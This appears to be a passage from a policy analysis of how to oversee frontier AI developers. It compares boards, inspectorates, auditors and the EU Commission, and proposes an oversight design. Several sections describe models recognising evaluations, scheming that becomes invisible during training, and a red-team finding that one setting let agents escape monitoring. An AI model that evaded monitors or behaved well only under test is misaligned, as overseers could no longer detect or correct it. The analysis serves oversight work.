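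Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo outside evaluation, although NPR reported in late September that no law did. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations.

A state can also act after something has gone wrong. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The court has not ruled on these allegations. Lawsuits are slow, but they can force a company to hand over internal documents, which none of the voluntary arrangements can do.

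The European Commission's powers come closest to those of an inspectorate. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and encourages but does not require them to use outside evaluators. But the Commission may demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers.

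The table compares the Commission with two of the overseers at OpenAI, using features from the comparison of boards and inspectorates at the start.

| Feature | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Apollo Research at OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Part-time directors of the nonprofit | Six outside researchers | Officials, with independent experts if needed |
| Basis for access | Agreements with two states | A contract with OpenAI | Law |
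| What it can examine | Safety and security processes, with no known staff to do so | Agreed claims, models and periods | Documents, models and source code |
| Comparison across companies | None | Some, through its work on other developers' models | All developers that the Act covers |
| Power to enforce | Can halt a release | None | Fines |

No federal law in the United States gives anyone comparable powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would bring in verification organisations at national level. Fathom helped to draft the bill, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of its sponsors that the company supported the plan for verification organisations. Lehane has said that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement to a patchwork of state ones. Congress had not passed the bill when CNBC described it in mid-October.

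## Which findings carry over to AI developers?

Almost all the evidence about overseers comes from places such as prisons, mines, banks and nuclear plants. AI developers have admitted embedded evaluators only since 2026, so anyone designing oversight for them has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. A practice that works in a coal mine may work at an AI developer for the same reason, or it may fail because that reason doesn't apply there.

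### A test for transfer

Whether a finding carries over depends on whether AI developers meet the conditions that the mechanism behind it needs. For example, Florida's inspectors reported more violations at restaurants that were new to them, possibly because they had no friends among the staff and had not got used to the restaurant's problems. This mechanism works only if a newcomer can recognise a violation on the first day. A restaurant inspector can, but someone new to an AI company's training systems probably can't. Sending a new inspector every time would therefore be a poor rule for AI, though slower rotation might still help.

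A government can create some missing conditions, such as a right of entry or a fund to pay auditors, but it can't legislate an agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, because that requires research. A finding can also pass the test and still have weak evidence behind it. For instance, few studies compare surprise visits with announced ones, so the case for surprise visits rests mostly on reasoning.

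| Finding | Why it works | What it needs | Does an AI developer meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise visits reveal more | Staff have no time to hide things | Inspectors who reach the evidence before staff can change it | Partly: staff can change files quickly, and outsiders need security checks before they can see anything |
| Rotation keeps inspectors alert | Newcomers question what others have come to accept | Spare inspectors who can learn the site quickly and have no ties to its staff | Mostly not: qualified people are few, and many know one another |
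| Back-checks keep auditors honest | Auditors expect someone to repeat their work | A measurement that gives a similar answer twice, and a penalty for false reports | Yes for facts, such as which tests the company ran; doubtful for a judgement that a model is safe |
| Auditors report more truthfully when the company neither chooses nor pays them | Leniency no longer wins them work | Several competent auditors, independent money, and a duty to admit whoever is assigned | Not yet, but a law could supply the money and the duty |
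| Volunteers help inspectors by passing on concerns | People confide in someone they trust, who tells someone with power | Private conversations, protection for those who speak, and inspectors who listen | Not yet: companies restrict whom staff may talk to and about what |

Surprise inspections are harder to arrange at an AI developer than at a mine. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that a developer may need time to vet visitors, give them secure devices and find staff to supervise them, and may even have to pause a large training run. An inspector who already has an account avoids most of this preparation and can open the logs for a random day at any hour. But developers have good security reasons to record what outsiders look at, and managers who can read that record will learn what interests the inspector. The record should therefore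 go to a security team that does not answer to the managers being inspected.

When a site changes fast, rotating inspectors loses less knowledge, because what they know about the site would soon be out of date anyway. In the earlier illustration, the best posting to a nuclear plant lasted four or five years. If the chance of recognising a problem levelled off at 50 per cent from the second year, the best posting would last three years. However, shorter postings require more inspectors.

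Back-checks may suit software better than chimneys, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model and a second team can test the same thing months later. In Gujarat, the back-checkers typically came ten days after the auditor, when the smoke could have changed. Retesting a saved model would readily expose an auditor who reported a test that nobody ran. It is harder to prove that an auditor's judgement was too favourable, because a model's answers vary between runs and two honest teams may interpret them differently. Models can also recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the outputs of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2 per cent of cases at one point in training and more than 20 per cent later.

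The argument for assigning auditors applies easily to AI developers, because a developer may not invite back an evaluator who disappoints it. But drawing evaluators at random makes sense only if several can do the same job. Many existing evaluators specialise, so a random draw could send biologists to examine a company's computer security.

Volunteers would be the hardest to introduce at AI developers. In Connecticut's nursing homes, they meet residents every week and brief inspectors who can demand records. At OpenAI, by contrast, if an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve the company. Volunteers would also have to protect trade secrets, so former engineers and academics might be more realistic candidates than ordinary members of the public.

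### What is different about AI developers

Close oversight of frontier developers is affordable because there are few of them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. ARI expects this to include only a handful of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

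The small number of developers also has a drawback, which affects inspectorates more than boards. An inspectorate's main advantage is that it can compare organisations, but it can find fewer patterns among six companies than among hundreds of factories. Developers may restrict comparison further. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would not hinder a board that oversees a single company.

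Inspectorates are better suited than boards to checking digital records because they can employ people able to read them. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the agents' activity look like something else, so that much of it was likely to escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is better evidence for embedded evaluators than the review of the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had told METR what was wrong. It shows that outsiders can find problems a company has not noticed, but Anthropic had invited the search and had no apparent wish to hide the flaw, so it does not show whether they can find concealed problems.

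Rapid change at AI developers is harder for part-time boards to follow than for on-site inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. An annual audit whose conclusions hold for six weeks is reliable for only about 12 per cent of the year. A board that meets quarterly could spend its meeting discussing safeguards that the company has already replaced. Even on-site inspectors may have to apply standards that have not kept up.

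The lack of a settled measure of safety is a bigger problem for inspectorates than for boards. Mine inspectors can compare a dust sample with a legal minimum, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) that there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI. They recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously instead of relying on a single test result. Inspectors would then have to check that the company follows those processes, which inspectors at Brook House apparently failed to do for the meetings about the use of force. A lay board can do some of this checking without a technical measure, for example by asking whether managers kept a promise or answered an employee's concern.

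Inspectorates also need more experts than boards do. Wills notes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that companies can offer much higher salaries than governments, and suggests that governments attract people by giving them real authority. An expert board needs only a few members, but the people who know most may hope to work in the industry again, which could make them less independent.

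Trade secrets restrict boards more than inspectorates, and lay boards most of all, because much of a board's value comes from talking freely to people and publishing what it learns. Reuters reports that developers may regard as crucial secrets some of the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Inspectorates can keep secrets more easily, but they are more exposed to spies. They may need access to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Inspecting weights only at the developer's premises would reduce this risk.

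At an AI developer, the model rather than a manager may be hiding the problem. Charnock and colleagues describe research suggesting that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goal, can increase during training and then stop being visible. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may find no trace of it, so testers would have to examine versions saved during training. Boards that rely on tips would do badly here, because employees can't report a problem they don't know about.

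### Should governments examine developers themselves?

Wills argues for government supervision. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training very large models, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. At first they might only spread good safety practices between developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

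This would avoid a weakness of the DNFSB, which can do little more than complain to Congress when the Department of Energy refuses access. An AI developer that refused access could lose its right to train models. The examiners at Wells Fargo are a harder case for Wills, because they had information and discretion and still accepted the bank's explanations for years. Wills acknowledges that supervisors can become too deferential. Requiring supervisors to test some evidence themselves, whatever managers tell them, would help more than giving them additional powers.

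His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, says that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, and concludes that frontier AI meets this condition. That conclusion is hard to establish while nobody has properly tried alternatives, such as audits by assigned auditors with back-checks, at an AI developer.

More intensive supervision would assign a permanent team to each developer and keep information flowing between examinations. The argument for it is that AI companies are complex, change quickly and could learn to satisfy a predictable inspection. Charnock and colleagues also favour continuous assessment, for similar reasons. But Davis-Besse had resident inspectors throughout the years that acid was eating into its reactor lid. A permanent team needs enough people and outsiders to review its conclusions. It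 could read many records remotely instead of always working in the company's offices, but it would probably hear less from staff that way.

Under ARI's blueprint, a standing federal team would examine each developer's safety practices, and separate teams would test its models. The examinations would be modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The two approaches complement each other because testers can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold without any response from the company, while examiners can find that the company skipped a test it had promised.

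Accredited private verifiers could join later, once the government had certified that enough existed. The developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, and the government would examine the same risk itself or, in the final phase, assign a second verifier. If the two results differed markedly, a review would follow. ARI would also rotate examiners, pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, and limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. A whistleblower's report could trigger a special examination.

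These rules fit the evidence from Gujarat well, because a lenient verifier would risk being contradicted by an examiner the developer had not chosen. But the blueprint depends heavily on the government wanting the truth. Most of what developers file about the automation of their research would stay confidential, and no separate board would have the right to publish the examiners' findings. The public might therefore never learn of bad news that officials preferred not to hear.

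### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do much of this work, overseen by an official body. They define four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The first level matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for all frontier developers. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more internal information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

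By their own account, therefore, no audit available today can rule out a serious concealed problem. A grade that included this warning would mislead readers less than the "superior" rating that the peanut plant received. The proposal also recognises the danger of letting companies shop for auditors, but it leaves open how best to pay the auditors. In Gujarat, payment from a central pool was part of the package that made audits more truthful, so a government shouldn't leave the method of payment until later.

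The proposed official body would resemble the PCAOB, the US accounting inspectorate. Tampering with audit files continued in countries that adopted similar bodies with salaried inspectors, so this one would also need surprise inspections and back-checks. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from it. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

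### Is it enough to choose the right board members?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokers. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board pays less attention to the public's priorities.

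One proposal would separate the jobs of writing the safety standards, building shared testing tools, and evaluating the models. Industry could pay for the tools but not the standards. Companies would also commit their money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

Brook House supports the view that membership rules aren't enough, because its board members were volunteers with no apparent financial interest in G4S, yet they adopted the managers' outlook. The Alaskan citizens' council is evidence against the need for strict limits on industry money, because it published a damning report on the company that funds it. A contract and a law protect its income and role. The DNFSB, by contrast, has public money but has lost some of its access. The evidence therefore better supports guaranteeing both money and access than banning industry money.

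### Can qualified evaluators be independent?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. It cites a concern that shared ideas about risk could turn the pool into a "monoculture". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluation organisations depend on the same network of charitable funders, and that the same people recur on their boards.

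Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

If these critics are right, adding evaluators will help less than it seems, because people with the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same problems.

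Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for having evaluators work closely with developers, but it does not show that those evaluators will stay independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. It also announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. This begins to carry out Amodei's September pledge, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic can end it.

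METR's discovery of the monitoring flaw shows that an evaluator with social ties to a developer can still find and report a problem. This was a mild test, though, because Anthropic could fix the flaw and take credit for inviting scrutiny. A finding that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test.

Each of Gyges's objections needs a different remedy. A law could make access irrevocable, and more money could pay for staff, but social ties are harder to change. An inspectorate could recruit from nuclear safety, banking supervision and computer security, and teach the recruits about AI. It could also test its evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend independent proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. For example, a few trusted officials could arrange for a known fault in a monitoring system and check whether the evaluators find it and report it in full.

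### A worked design for one developer

The design below gives a single developer a board, a resident team and a rotating test team. It assumes a new law that guarantees access, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Body | Staffing | Main work | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | Seven part-time members, three lay and four expert, plus four staff | Hears employees' concerns in private, assigns outside auditors, and publishes a list of unfixed problems | The legislature and the public |
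| Resident team | Eight inspectors on staggered three-year postings | Reads logs, attends meetings, interviews staff and follows up concerns | The chief inspector |
| Test team | Twelve specialists who spend two months a year at each of six developers | Repeats the company's tests and tries to defeat its safeguards | The head of testing, who reports to the chief inspector |

A committee of the legislature appoints the board, and the board has no say over who works for the inspectorate. A public fund, financed by a levy on developers, pays for both. The chief inspector can order a developer to stop a dangerous activity, and must send every serious finding to the board and to the developer's directors. The directors have 30 days to reply. If the chief inspector fails to act, the board can tell the public that a serious finding exists, without revealing technical secrets.

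Covering six developers this way would take 84 full-time staff: 24 for the boards, 48 residents and the 12 testers. That is less than a quarter of the 371 people who worked for the five UK inspectorates in 2014, though AI specialists would cost more per person.

Suppose an employee tells the board that the company's monitoring system does not cover some of its AI agents. The board passes this to the residents without naming the employee. The residents compare the list of agents with the monitoring logs, and ask for other records so that managers can't easily guess what prompted the request. On its next visit, before reading the residents' conclusions, the test team tries to run an agent without triggering the monitors. If the company refuses access to a system, an independent arbitrator decides within five days, and the board publishes the refusal. Kalkar and colleagues also propose binding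 arbitration for such disputes.

### Where the design could still miss a problem

Now suppose nobody has complained yet, and managers know about the gap in monitoring but leave it out of their reports. The table gives invented probabilities that each part of the design will discover the gap within a year.

| Situation | Residents find it | Test team finds it | An employee tells the board | At least one of these happens |
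|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logs contain signs of the gap | 40% | 30% | 20% | 66% |
| The logs leave these agents out | 10% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| The logs leave them out, and only a few people know | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23% |

The last column assumes that the three chances are independent, so the figure in the first row, for example, is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). The true figures would be lower if residents and testers tended to miss the same things. Somebody also has to act on the discovery. If that happens four times out of five, the chance of a remedy falls to 53, 28 and 18 per cent in the three situations.

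Both professional teams do badly when the logs are incomplete, because both start from the company's own records. The test team could compare the logs with a record that the same managers don't control, such as the data centre's record of computing time. If the logs covered only 93 per cent of that time, the company would have to explain the other 7 per cent. But a few unlogged agents might use so little computing time that the gap would look like an ordinary error in the records.

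The design is weakest when no employee suspects a problem and the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The board would receive no tip, and the residents would probably find nothing alarming in the logs. The test team would have the best chance of noticing, but it is away for ten months of the year. The residents could save copies of new models for the team to examine later, though the company might already be using them by then.
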